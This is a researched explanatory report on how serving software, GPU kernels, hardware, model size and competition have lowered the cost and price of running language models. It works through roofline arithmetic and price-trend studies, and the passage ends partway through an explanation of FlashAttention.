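# How much serving software and GPU kernels have cut the cost of running language models

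## What does it cost to produce a token?

A large language model is a neural network, usually with billions of numerical parameters (its weights), that reads text and continues it. It processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and most companies that sell access to a model charge by the million tokens. Inference, the running of a trained model, happens mostly on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications in parallel. It needs two layers of software. Kernels are small programs that each carry out one operation on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. The serving system, the layer above, queues users' requests, groups them, manages memory and runs the model on one or more chips.

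The price of a given level of performance has fallen several-fold a year. Better kernels and serving systems are one reason. New chips, smaller models and competition between sellers are others, and all of them have been at work at once. Telling them apart takes a model of what a token costs, and the core of that model is a single division:

*cost per token = chip cost per hour ÷ tokens produced per hour*

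The hourly cost is mostly the price of the chip. In *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, Yuan and Long (2026) spread the $350,000 price of a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs over two years of continuous use and add electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. They argue for a rival kind of chip, but this part of their accounting is conventional. The server costs $21 an hour, or about $2.60 per GPU, and only $1 of the $21 is electricity. An owner therefore pays nearly the whole amount whether or not the chip is busy, so the cost of a token depends on how many tokens the chip produces in that hour.

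### Prefill, decode and the roofline

Inference has two phases, which Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, call prefill and decode. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in parallel, in one pass. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, with a new pass for each, because each token depends on the ones before it. In either phase, a model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The chip also has to move the weights from its memory to its arithmetic units once per pass, which covers thousands of tokens in prefill but only one in decode for a single user.

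During decode, the chip also has to read the KV cache for every new token. The cache stores a set of keys and values for each earlier token, which the model's attention layers use to compare the current position with every earlier one. Storing them saves the system from recomputing them each time. All users can share the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. Pope and colleagues calculated that, with an older form of attention, 512 conversations of 2,048 tokens each on a model of more than 500 billion parameters would need 3 TB of cache, three times the size of the model.

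Whether arithmetic or memory sets the pace depends on how many operations the chip performs for each byte it reads. Chip engineers use the roofline model for this, which *RooflineBench* (2026) gives in one line:

*attainable speed = the smaller of peak arithmetic and (operations per byte × memory bandwidth)*

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read its memory. Dividing peak arithmetic speed by bandwidth gives the ridge point, the number of operations per byte at which the arithmetic and bandwidth limits meet. For Nvidia's B200, it is about 584 operations per byte at 8-bit precision, based on Yuan and Long's figures. Decode for one user performs only one or two operations per byte, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). At that rate, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

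Batching and quantization both reduce the amount of weight data the chip must read per token. Batching runs many users' requests through the model together, so the chip reads each weight once for all of them. Quantization stores or computes the model's numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per weight to 8 halves what the chip must read, and going to 4 halves it again. The rounding can make answers worse, though often not by much. In *InferenceX v2*, an inference benchmark from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) found that the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 scored very slightly higher at 8 bits than at 4 on a set of school mathematics problems. They call these problems very easy, so a harder test might show a wider gap.

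### A worked example

This example uses a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, running on one chip. The model has 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each, so its weights take up 70 GB. The chip is roughly a B200, with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 180 GB of memory, and we assume it costs $3 an hour.

With one request, and ignoring the cache, each pass takes at least 70 GB ÷ 8 TB/s = 8.75 milliseconds. That limits decode to about 114 tokens a second, or 411,000 an hour, at a cost of about $7.29 per million tokens.

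If the chip runs 64 requests together, it still reads 70 GB per pass, but each pass yields 64 tokens, so the cost drops to about $0.11 per million tokens. The arithmetic grows 64-fold, to about 9 trillion operations per pass, but at peak speed this takes the chip only about 2 milliseconds, and it can do the arithmetic while it reads.

The $0.11 is too low because real requests have a context. Suppose that each request has 8,192 tokens of context, and that the model has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads of size 128 and an 8-bit cache. Each cached token then takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 bytes (the 2 stands for key and value), so each request takes about 1.34 GB and all 64 take 86 GB, which is more than the weights. The chip now reads 156 GB per pass, which takes 19.5 milliseconds and raises the cost to about $0.25 per million tokens.

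| Requests in the batch (8,192 tokens of context each) | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 112 | $7.43 |
| 8 | 99 | 793 | $1.05 |
| 32 | 71 | 2,266 | $0.37 |
| 64 | 51 | 3,284 | $0.25 |

Larger batches bring diminishing savings. Each request has its own cache, so at 8,192 tokens of context, reading the caches alone costs about $0.14 per million tokens, however many requests share the weights. Memory also limits the batch, because the weights leave 110 GB free, enough for 81 such requests. Without caches, the chip could handle about 290 requests at once before arithmetic became the limit, at a cost of roughly $0.025 per million tokens.

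Prefill gets near the chip's peak arithmetic speed. At that speed, the chip could process an 8,192-token prompt in about a quarter of a second, whereas generating the same number of tokens one by one for a single user would take over a minute.

The example also helps explain why one technique can produce different savings. Suppose the weights are stored in 4 bits instead of 8 and the cache is unchanged. For a single request with no cache, the cost halves, from $7.29 to about $3.65. For 64 requests at 8,192 tokens each, it falls by about a fifth, from $0.25 to $0.20, because the weights are then less than half of what the chip reads.

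All of these figures are bounds that assume the chip reads its memory at the full advertised rate and never waits for anything else. *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook, puts the weight-reading bound within a factor of 1.5 of reality when caches are small, batches are not large and chips exchange little data. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured larger gaps in some cases when decoding one request at a time with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On the same model and context length, a slow Nvidia L4 reached about 81% of the speed that its bandwidth allows, while a fast H100 reached only 27%. Part of the gap on the H100 was the time that the host processor takes to launch each kernel. Replaying a recorded sequence of launches to reduce that time made decode 1.26 times as fast on the H100, against 1.03 times on the L4. Chen ran standard PyTorch code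 and not a production server, so 27% is a poor guide to what a large provider gets, but the speedup shows that engineers can narrow the gap.

### Throughput against interactivity

Throughput is the number of tokens a chip produces per second, summed over all users, and it determines the cost of a token. Interactivity is the number of tokens per second that one user receives. As the batch in the first table grows, throughput rises and the cost of a token falls, but interactivity falls too. Whoever runs the model has to choose a balance between the two, so the cost of a token varies with the chosen interactivity, even for the same model on the same chip.

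A GPU produces far fewer tokens in total when each user receives them faster. In one configuration reported in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a GPU produced about 5,900 tokens a second when each user received about 25, but about 200, a thirtieth as many, when each user received 260. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a limit study by Nvidia researchers, shows a similar tradeoff. It calculates that eight idealized chips running a 70-billion-parameter model with 4,096 tokens of context could produce either 486 tokens a second for a single user or 48,000 in total, with each user receiving 43.

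Patel and colleagues estimate that serving DeepSeek R1 on B200s costs about $0.56 per million output tokens at 50 tokens a second per user and about $4 at 125, or roughly seven times the cost for 2.5 times the speed. They compare this with the "fast mode" that Anthropic launched alongside Claude Opus 4.6, which offered roughly 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price. The match is suggestive at best because Opus is a different model, but it illustrates how a seller can reasonably charge several prices for the same model on the same hardware, depending on speed.

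A claimed improvement such as "ten times cheaper" means little without the interactivity at which it was measured, because the gain can be huge at the fast end of the curve and close to nothing at the cheap end, or the reverse.

### What the simple model leaves out

Nothing in the worked example stops an operator from going faster by splitting the model over more chips, so that each reads only its share of the weights. Eight chips should give one user 914 tokens a second, and eighty chips ten times that. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, set out to explain why services are nowhere near this. His model is still a roofline at heart, with a term added in front:

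*time per token = network and kernel time + the larger of (bytes read ÷ total bandwidth) and (operations ÷ total arithmetic)*

The added term is mostly time spent waiting. Chips that share a layer have to combine their partial results, four times per layer by Erdil's count, and on H100s each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds however little data moves. Launching a kernel adds about 4 microseconds to each step. An 80-layer model goes through 320 of these steps per token, which take about 3.5 milliseconds in total, so a user would get fewer than 290 tokens a second even if reading the weights took no time. The delays also grow with the number of chips, so past some point another chip adds more waiting than it saves in reading. Erdil puts that point at 24 chips and 152 tokens a second for an 8-bit, 70-billion-parameter model on H100s.

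Because faster memory does not shorten those delays, the top speed of a dense model rises only with about the cube root of bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth makes the fastest possible service about 26% faster. At the opposite end of the curve, in the worked example, reading memory accounts for the whole cost of a token, so the same doubling on the same hardware would halve that cost.

Network traffic is a separate limit. A chip reads the same weights per pass for one user or a hundred, but the data that chips send each other grows with the batch. A fast service keeps its batches small to limit this traffic, which raises the cost per token. Erdil derives that with unlimited network bandwidth, the fastest possible service would cost only about three times as much as the arithmetic alone. He calls that result unrealistic and attributes the much wider spread of costs in practice to the network.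 At the small batches that fast services run, though, the fixed delay of each exchange outweighs the time spent moving data. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a shorter account of the same work, estimates that the time spent moving data overtakes the fixed delay at batches of 500 or more per GPU.

A recent measurement also points to time spent waiting. GLM-5, a model that uses only part of its parameters for each token, has to read about 42 GB per token at 8 bits. Eight B200s have a combined bandwidth of 64 TB/s, which limits them to about 1,500 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis reports that TileRT, an engine that compiles the entire decode phase into one continuously running kernel to avoid launches, reached up to 500 tokens a second. That was more than three times the best result from conventional engines at the same precision, but still a third of the limit.

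In Erdil's model, long contexts raise costs the most. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, needs about 360 KB of cache per token. With 100,000 tokens of context, the chips must read 36 GB of cache for each token they generate. At $2 an hour for an H100, this reading alone costs $6.06 per million tokens, regardless of batch size.

For the effect of quantization Erdil gives figures for Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, at the operating points that his model picks out as the best deal for customers who value speed highly:

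| Weight precision | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 83 | $0.70 |
| 8 bits | 99 | $0.37 |
| 4 bits | 122 | $0.23 |

The shape of the curves and the rough magnitudes in Erdil's model look solid, but the figures don't look accurate to the cent. Erdil assumes that H100s sustain 75% of their advertised bandwidth and 70% of their advertised arithmetic. Applying his bandwidth discount and kernel delays to the worked example raises its $0.25 to about $0.35, which seems a fair indication of how optimistic the bound is for a well-run server. When he compared the model with the 2024 market, the leading provider of Llama 3 70B was faster for its price than the model allowed, even at 8 bits, until he added speculative decoding (drafting several tokens with little compute and checking them in one pass of the main model). He also set how much customers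 value speed to fit the price data.

### From cost to price, and to the cost of a task

What a customer pays is further from the chip:

*price per token = cost per token, adjusted for idle capacity, + margin*

*cost per task = cost per token × tokens used*

Idle capacity raises the cost of a token because operators pay for chips even when demand is low. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, published rare figures for one day in early 2025. The Decoder reported that a server with eight H800 GPUs, at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, produced 14,800 output tokens a second, with each user receiving 20 to 22 a second. That is about $0.30 per million output tokens. According to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*, the service used 278 servers at its peak and 226.75 on average. If DeepSeek had reserved all 278 for the full day, each token would have cost about 23%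 more. Instead, it moved machines to research and training at night, a saving that kernel benchmarks don't measure.

DeepSeek's margin is theoretical because it compares a daily cost of $87,072 with the $562,027 the company would have earned by charging R1's list price for every token. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* quotes DeepSeek's admission that actual revenue was "substantially lower", since it charged for only some of its services. Patel and colleagues, working from outside the company, made a similar estimate for Crusoe, a cloud company that charged $5.40 per million output tokens for R1. They put the cost at no more than $2.955 and the gross margin at up to 45%, before accounting for any idle time. Margins of this size leave room for prices to fall considerably without any change in engineering.

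Input tokens usually have a lower price than output tokens because prefill uses more of the GPU's available arithmetic than decode does, which is also why prefill is faster. Erdil estimates that decode at practical speeds uses about 17% of an H100's usable arithmetic for the 16-bit Llama model, and that prefill probably uses 50% or more, so an input token should cost about a third as much as an output token. He notes that OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o had roughly that ratio.

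Using more tokens on a task can cancel the savings from a lower price per token. If the price falls by 90% but a reasoning model uses ten times as many tokens on the same question, the customer pays the same amount.

The causes that later sections examine act on different parts of these equations:

| Cause | Term that it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Tokens per hour | Less waiting, fewer trips to memory |
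| Serving systems | Tokens per hour, idle capacity | Bigger batches, better use of memory and of quiet hours |
| New chips | Tokens per hour, chip cost per hour | More bandwidth, memory and arithmetic, often at a higher hourly cost |
| Smaller, distilled or sparser models | Tokens per hour | Fewer bytes and operations per token |
| Competition | Margin | Lower markups |
| Length of answer | Tokens per task | Shorter or longer reasoning |

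Distilled models are small models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Sparser models use a smaller fraction of their parameters for each token.

Gains in tokens per hour multiply, so if a chip gives three times the tokens per dollar and software doubles its output, the cost per token falls sixfold. There is no single correct way to divide that reduction into percentages for the chip and the software. Some gains also can't be assigned to a single row, such as those from quantization, which depend on the software that runs it. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 should cut the weight data read to a quarter, but in Chen's tests on the L4, one common software path reduced the time per token only from 62.3 milliseconds to 59.4. Another, with kernels tuned for that generation of chip, reduced it to 17.4.

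## How fast have prices fallen, and what do the price records say about the causes?

The price of a million tokens from a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold, from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index 2025, as cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, lists the steps between the same two prices, using a multiple-choice exam called MMLU to measure quality. Each step was a switch to a different model or version: from GPT-3.5 at $20 to GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2.00, a later version of Turbo at $0.75, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku at $0.50, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash at $0.13, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at $0.10 and finally Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B at $0.07.

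Taking logarithms turns the cost equations of the previous section into a sum:

*change in log price = change in log chip cost per hour − change in log tokens per hour + change in log markup*

Markup here covers both the seller's margin and the cost of idle chips. Serving software, faster chips and smaller models all affect tokens per hour, but a price list shows only the price, on the left-hand side of the equation. We can learn more about causes from a price record if its design holds more of the right-hand terms constant.

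### Why the yearly figures run from 1.07 to 900

Epoch AI took past scores on six benchmarks as milestones, tracked the lowest price per token among models that reached each one, and fitted an exponential trend to those prices. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell by a factor of 40 per year. The 21 fitted trends range from 9-fold to 900-fold per year, with a median close to 50. The 900-fold trend uses only four prices over seven months. GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024, and by December Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, had the same score on GPQA Diamond for $0.12. That is a 62-fold fall, and the 900-fold rate comes from extending the fitted trend to a full year. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest falls are also the most recent and may not last.

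Prices per token also don't count the extra tokens that newer reasoning models use on each question. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) instead calculated the price of whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged for them. The prices came from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks models and their sellers. They found that from April 2024 to November 2025, prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, they estimated a factor of 4.7 a year, but from only 13 data points and with a 90% interval from 0.68 to 32, so the price may have risen. They attribute getting lower figures than Epoch AI to counting tokens, studying a later period and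 having almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Epoch AI has since started pricing tasks too, and in September 2026 Epoch AI put the fall at 13 times a year. The study behind that number is Emberson and Roodman's *The Plunging Price of Thought*. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, it follows the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, counting all the tokens a model uses. Since 2023 the cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter on average. Just after some model first reaches a score, though, the cost of that score falls by 66% a quarter, and two years later by only 32%. As yearly rates, these are roughly 75 times and a little under 5 times. (The study's chart also shows far larger falls over five years, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the values before 2023 are extrapolations.)

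The age of a capability therefore explains a good part of the spread between studies. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern when they sorted models by score. The price of the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of the lowest fell by a factor of 1.7. A study that tracks scores models have only recently reached will report a much steeper fall than one that tracks older scores, even if both use the same price lists.

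All three of these studies track the cheapest models on the market. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) covered the whole market by regressing each model's list price on the month and a capability score that combines 4,605 benchmark results. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. The central estimate ranges from about 29% to 59%, depending on how Zhu handles errors in the capability score and whether the score includes six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data. Zhu also tracked the price of each unchanged model from month to month, and those prices fell by only about 7% a year.

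| Price record | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest token from any model at a past score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times, median about 50 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest answer to a test question at a past score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Whole benchmark run, on the cheapest models for their score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 12 times |
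| Zhu, constant capability | Average listed token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times (1.4 to 2.4) |
| Zhu, unchanged models | The same model's listed token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 times |

The yearly rate also depends on which months are included. Half of the fall in Zhu's index happened in two months, February and September 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Starting one month later lowers the yearly rate from 0.51 to 0.43. An earlier version of the paper ran the index to August 2026 and reported 0.73, but Zhu had taken the August prices from live websites and all the earlier ones from archived pages, and this difference in sources changed the index.

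Zhu's three series for the price per completed task start in different months and move in different directions. One rises by 0.31 a year from April 2025, another rises by 0.79 from September 2025, and the third falls by 0.48 from March 2026. All three intervals include zero, and Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in the earlier version. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis counted tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The series also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they are not evidence against the 13-fold figure.

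### Why the best model still costs more each year

A buyer who always wants the best available model sees none of these savings. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on their three benchmarks rose by a factor of about 3 to 18 a year. This is compatible with the falling prices, which are for reaching a fixed score rather than the highest one. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, the record costs ten times as much as before. Newer record-holders are often larger, and they reason for longer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

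Gundlach and colleagues fitted the trend in scores twice, with and without holding the cost of the run fixed, to see how much of the progress came from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, holding cost fixed cut the yearly gain from 1.30 to 0.68 on their scale, so about half of the apparent progress was associated with more expensive inference. The effect was much smaller on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. The range of 3 to 18 is rough because it comes from five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

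Researchers disagree about how long this burden lasts. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that progress through longer reasoning brings a lasting cost, because every use requires paying for inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of any given capability soon falls, so the burden may not persist. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, looked at tasks that models can complete for less than a fixed fraction of what a human would charge, and found that progress on them was just as fast.

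### Splitting the fall into causes

Gundlach and colleagues are unusual in trying to divide the price fall among its causes with published estimates. Their starting point is a regression:

*log(price of the benchmark run) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time + error*

The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient c is the yearly change in log price at a fixed score, so the price of a model with that score falls by a factor of e^−c each year. The main version includes only models on the price-performance frontier, which excludes any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price. On GPQA Diamond, this gives the yearly factor of 5.3.

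They then repeat the regression with open-weight models only and find that prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond. Anyone can download these models' weights and sell access to them, so competition between hosts should keep prices close to the cost of running the models. If so, changes in margin explain little of the 4.6-fold fall. Dividing the earlier figure of 5.3 by 4.6 leaves a factor of 1.15 a year for competition. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43, their figure for the yearly fall in the cost of computing hardware, leaves 3.2 for all other technical improvements.

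Logarithms turn these factors into percentage shares. For GPQA Diamond, ln 5.3 is about 1.67, of which hardware accounts for 0.36, other technical progress for 1.17 and competition for 0.14. The same steps with the AIME figures give a rather different answer:

| Cause | GPQA Diamond: yearly factor | Share | AIME: yearly factor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.43 | 21% | 1.43 | 15% |
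| Everything technical but hardware | 3.2 | 70% | 3.3 | 48% |
| Competition | 1.15 | 9% | 2.5 | 37% |
| Total | 5.3 | 100% | 11.7 | 100% |

Gundlach and colleagues' hardware factor of 1.43 appears slightly too high. They took their source to mean that the cost of fixed performance falls 30% a year, and 1 ÷ 0.7 is 1.43. But the source, a note by Robi Rahman at Epoch AI, is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which implies a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would lower the hardware share to about 16% on GPQA Diamond and 11% on AIME and raise the technical factor to about 3.5 or 3.6, but it wouldn't change the ranking of the causes.

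Sampling error is a much bigger problem. The 90% interval for the GPQA Diamond trend runs from 2.4 to 11.5 for all models and from 2.2 to 9.6 for open ones. The competition factor is the ratio of these two trends. If we treat them as independent, which is only roughly right because some models are in both samples, the factor could lie between about 0.4 and 3.4 for GPQA Diamond, and between about 0.8 and 8 for AIME. Both ranges include 1, so competition may have contributed nothing. The intervals may also be too narrow, because a model whose price changed counts as several data points and the regression treats their errors as unrelated.

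The competition factor has another oddity. Companies charge the same price for a token whether it goes into a science question or a mathematics problem, so it is hard to see why falling margins would make science 1.15 times cheaper a year and mathematics 2.5 times. The frontier does consist of different models on each test, which could explain some of the gap. But a more natural reading is that closed models improved faster at mathematics than open ones did, or came to need fewer tokens for it, and that the ratio counts this as competition. The open-weight trend, by contrast, is almost the same on both tests, at 4.6 and 4.7. (The paper's text also defines the competition factor as closed models against open ones, while its tables give trends only for all models and for open ones. A ratio with closed models alone would probably be somewhat larger.)

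The estimated decline also depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues add open-weight models off the frontier, the factor by which prices fall each year shrinks from 4.6 to 1.2 on GPQA Diamond, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4, and from 4.7 to 2.7 on AIME. After the hardware adjustment, the GPQA Diamond factor is 0.85, which means the price rises. They suggest that models off the frontier may be designed for other aims, such as speed or skills that these tests don't cover, and a customer who shops around buys from the frontier. Still, limiting the sample to frontier models creates part of the decline, because a later model is included only if it beats the earlier ones on score or price.

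Even an exact factor of 3 wouldn't show how much serving software and kernels contributed. Gundlach and colleagues call it algorithmic progress, which they define broadly enough to include better training data, distillation and sparser models. If a new 8-billion-parameter model matches an old 70-billion-parameter one, the entire saving counts as algorithmic progress, even if the new model runs on last year's kernels. If the other technical causes did not make inference more expensive, the factor is a loose upper limit on the savings from serving that reached customers: about 3 times a year in this period, give or take a factor of two.

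### How much can competition explain?

*How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* notes that competition stops cutting prices once they reach the competitive level, whereas innovation could plausibly go on for longer. This limit gives a way to check the AIME figure. A competition factor of 2.5 a year compounds to about 4.2 over the 19 months of the data. Even if sellers had no margin left at the end, they would have needed a gross margin of about 76% at the start. If they ended with 45%, the upper estimate for Crusoe's margin on DeepSeek R1 in the previous section, they would have needed 87%. Margins that high are possible for a model with no close rival, but a fall of this kind can happen only once. The GPQA Diamond factor would need a starting margin of only 20%.

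Other evidence for competition is circumstantial. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices dropped suddenly for closed models scoring between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond, but not for open-weight models at the same level, and they suspect market pressure. Emberson and Roodman found that costs fall fastest just after a score is first reached, which would also fit. They suggest, but do not test, that a company with a new capability can charge a premium until rivals catch up. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* attributes the loss of this premium to both competition and engineering. I would not attribute any more of the price decline to shrinking margins based on the timing alone, because the first model to reach a score is often large and inefficient, and its successors can be cheaper to run as soon as they are released.

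*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) puts more weight on competition. Using a statistical test on 60 list prices, Du finds the strongest break in the trend in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens and DeepSeek entered the market with a model at $0.14. Du argues that competition then replaced technology as the driver of price cuts. Du also estimates that OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% over three years, using proxies because sales data were unavailable. For reasoning models, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, and DeepSeek soon offered R1 at $0.55, or 96% less. Du concludes that the premium came from market power, since otherwise no company could sell reasoning so cheaply at a profit. This reasoning holds for R1, but o1 may have cost far more to run, and OpenAI has not disclosed its size.

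PYMNTS reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026. Competition may have forced the timing, and lower costs may have made the cuts affordable, but price lists alone are not enough to separate the two causes. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* takes its own price series as a sign of both a more competitive market and large gains in efficiency.

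### A residual of 103.7%

Du also divides the cost reduction among causes, and software's share appears much larger. Du attributes 103.7% of the reduction to "total factor productivity" and −0.9% to GPU hardware, and concludes that software and architectural innovation drove the decline.

The method goes back to the economist Robert Solow, who estimated how much of a country's growth came from capital and labor and attributed the rest to productivity. Du writes the output of tokens as *Q = A × f(K, L, E)*, where K stands for GPUs, L for engineering labor, E for energy and A for technology, which covers everything the measured inputs don't explain. Its share exceeds 100% here because the combined share of the measured inputs is slightly negative, meaning they would have made tokens a little more expensive on their own.

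Du's data are prices, so A also includes cuts in margin that involve no change in technology. If competition drove the fall from May 2024 on, as Du's own account has it, much of this residual is competition rather than technology. A also includes the effects of smaller models, distillation and any improvement in chips that the GPU term misses. A chip that costs the same as the last one and produces twice the tokens would look like a large gain in productivity with no change in hardware cost. Du gives no input data or calculation for the split, so readers can't tell how the GPU term handles such a case.

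Other parts of the paper also call for caution. Du's headline fall of 600 times compares GPT-3 at $60 in 2020 with Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10 in 2025, again two different models. The estimated trends are much slower, with prices halving every 1.10 years among cheap models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones. But Du sorts models into these tiers partly by price, and a tier limited to models below $0.50 can't show the fall of a model that started at $30. The paper also classifies GPT-4 inconsistently, as a flagship in one passage and as the start of the mid-priced trend in another. Du's productivity index, which relies on a rough quality score, shows almost no gain between late 2024 and late 2025, while Zhu's index fell by more than half over nearly the same months.

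### The price of a model that doesn't change

A cleaner study would track the price of one open-weight model across several hosts for a few years. Because the weights stay the same, better training, distillation and smaller models couldn't explain a fall in price. Dividing the price by the chips' rental price would leave a figure that depends only on how many tokens each host gets from a chip and on the host's markup. Competition between hosts should keep the markup small, so most of the remaining fall would come from serving software, kernels and newer chips that produce more tokens for the same rent.

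Epoch AI's price table lists a few models at more than one date. Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, cost $0.20 per million tokens in December 2023 and $0.13 in April 2024. Over the same months, the price of the 13-billion-parameter version fell from $0.35 to $0.22. These are falls of 35% and 37% in a little over four months, equivalent to 3.2-fold and 3.8-fold a year. The hardware trend that Gundlach and colleagues use would account for a factor of about 1.14 over that period, which leaves roughly 1.35 to 1.4 for software and margins. Two models at two dates are weak evidence, and many new hosts may have been undercutting each other at the time. Still, the price of a fixed model can fall quickly. In the same table, OpenAI's price for GPT-3 fell from $60 to $20 between November 2021 and September 2022.

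The broader record is very different. Zhu's series for unchanged models is the closest large-scale match to that design, although it mixes open and closed models, and it fell 7% a year. Of 203 models that Zhu could price in both July and August 2026, 72% kept the same price. In a subset of 56 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, the prices of unchanged models rose during 2025, while the price at constant capability fell about sevenfold. New models accounted for nearly all of the decline, and GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek R1 moved Zhu's index most. The two nano models are the smallest in their families, which suggests that model size may be a cause.

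Serving software may have saved more than 7% a year, because companies rarely change the list prices of existing models. Gundlach and colleagues found just one case in their data of a closed model whose token price changed, so a company that halves its cost of serving such a model normally keeps the savings or uses them to lower the price of its next model. Zhu notes that, similarly, an official index of microprocessor prices missed much of the decline once manufacturers stopped cutting the list prices of older chips, because the index followed those prices.

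Open-weight models should be less prone to this, but their prices are also hard to interpret. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* reports that hosts charge quite different prices for the same model, and that the developer often charges well above the cheapest. A host may cut its price by quantizing more heavily or serving each user more slowly, in which case the product is no longer quite the same. Old models also lose customers, and with fewer requests to batch together, the cost per token rises even if the software improves. Gundlach and colleagues saw some prices rise over time, generally because the cheapest hosts had stopped offering an old model, and they excluded those increases from their data. A fair test would have to compare hosts at the same precision and speed, and stop once demand for the model had faded.

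## How much do faster attention and low-precision matrix kernels save?

A faster kernel lowers the cost of a token only to the extent that the chip was spending time on that kernel. If a kernel takes a fraction f of each pass through the model and engineers make it s times as fast, then

*overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)*

By Amdahl's law, the effect of a faster kernel on a whole pass depends on both the kernel's speedup and its share of the running time. If attention takes 30% of a pass, doubling its speed makes the whole pass 1.18 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast attention kernel would make it only 1.43 times as fast. Announcements of new kernels usually give the kernel's own speedup. Its share of the running time depends on the model, the context length and the batch, so the same kernel can save one operator a lot and another almost nothing.

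Most of a language model's running time goes to attention kernels, which compare each token with the earlier ones, and matrix multiplication kernels, which apply the model's weights.

### FlashAttention

Each layer of a model has several attention heads that work in parallel. In each head, every token has a query, a key and a value, which are vectors of typically 128 numbers. With N tokens, the head stacks these into matrices Q, K and V and computes

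*S = QKᵀ ÷ √d, P = softmax(S), O = PV*

where d is the length of the vectors. Each row of S contains one token's scores against the others, softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and O is the weighted average of the values. S and P each have N × N entries. At 8,192 tokens and 16 bits per entry, each takes up 134 MB per head, while Q, K and V take about 2 MB each.

Older software wrote S to the GPU's main memory, read it back to compute P, wrote P and read that back too. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, removed this traffic by using the small memories that sit next to the arithmetic units. On Nvidia's A100, these hold only 192 KB for each of the chip's 108 processors, but they are about ten times as fast as main memory. In its current form, the algorithm works like this:

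1. Load a tile of queries (for example, 128 of them) into on-chip memory.
2. Load a tile of keys and values, and compute the scores between the two tiles.
3. Update three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ) and the unfinished output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining keys and values, then divide the output by ℓ and write it to main memory.

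Softmax seems to rule this out, because it divides by a sum over the whole row. The running quantities get around that:

*new m = the larger of old m and the largest score in the tile*

*new ℓ = e^(old m − new m) × old ℓ + the sum of e^(score − new m) over the tile*

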